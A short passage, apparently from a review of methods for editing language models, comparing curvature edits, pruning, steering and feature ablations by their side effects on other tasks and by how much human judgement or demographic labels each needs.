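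The curvature edit of the language model has the most visible collateral damage, partly because Merullo and colleagues looked for it so widely. Marks and colleagues' classifier performs only one task, so their result doesn't show how the same ablations would affect a language model that people use for other tasks too. Mueller and colleagues' steering results are a reason to test whether the ablations would harm performance on those other tasks.

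In earlier experiments, Sun and colleagues reset the largest weight changes and Nadaf projected out a persona during fine-tuning, but neither tested whether wanted transfer survived.

The methods also differ in the kind of error they remove. Doshi and colleagues' pruning and the curvature edit need little human judgement, but they target behaviour specific to individual examples. The two feature ablations target general rules, and both needed outside information to choose the features: either a person's view of what the classification of a nurse's biography should depend on, or labels for the demographic groups.
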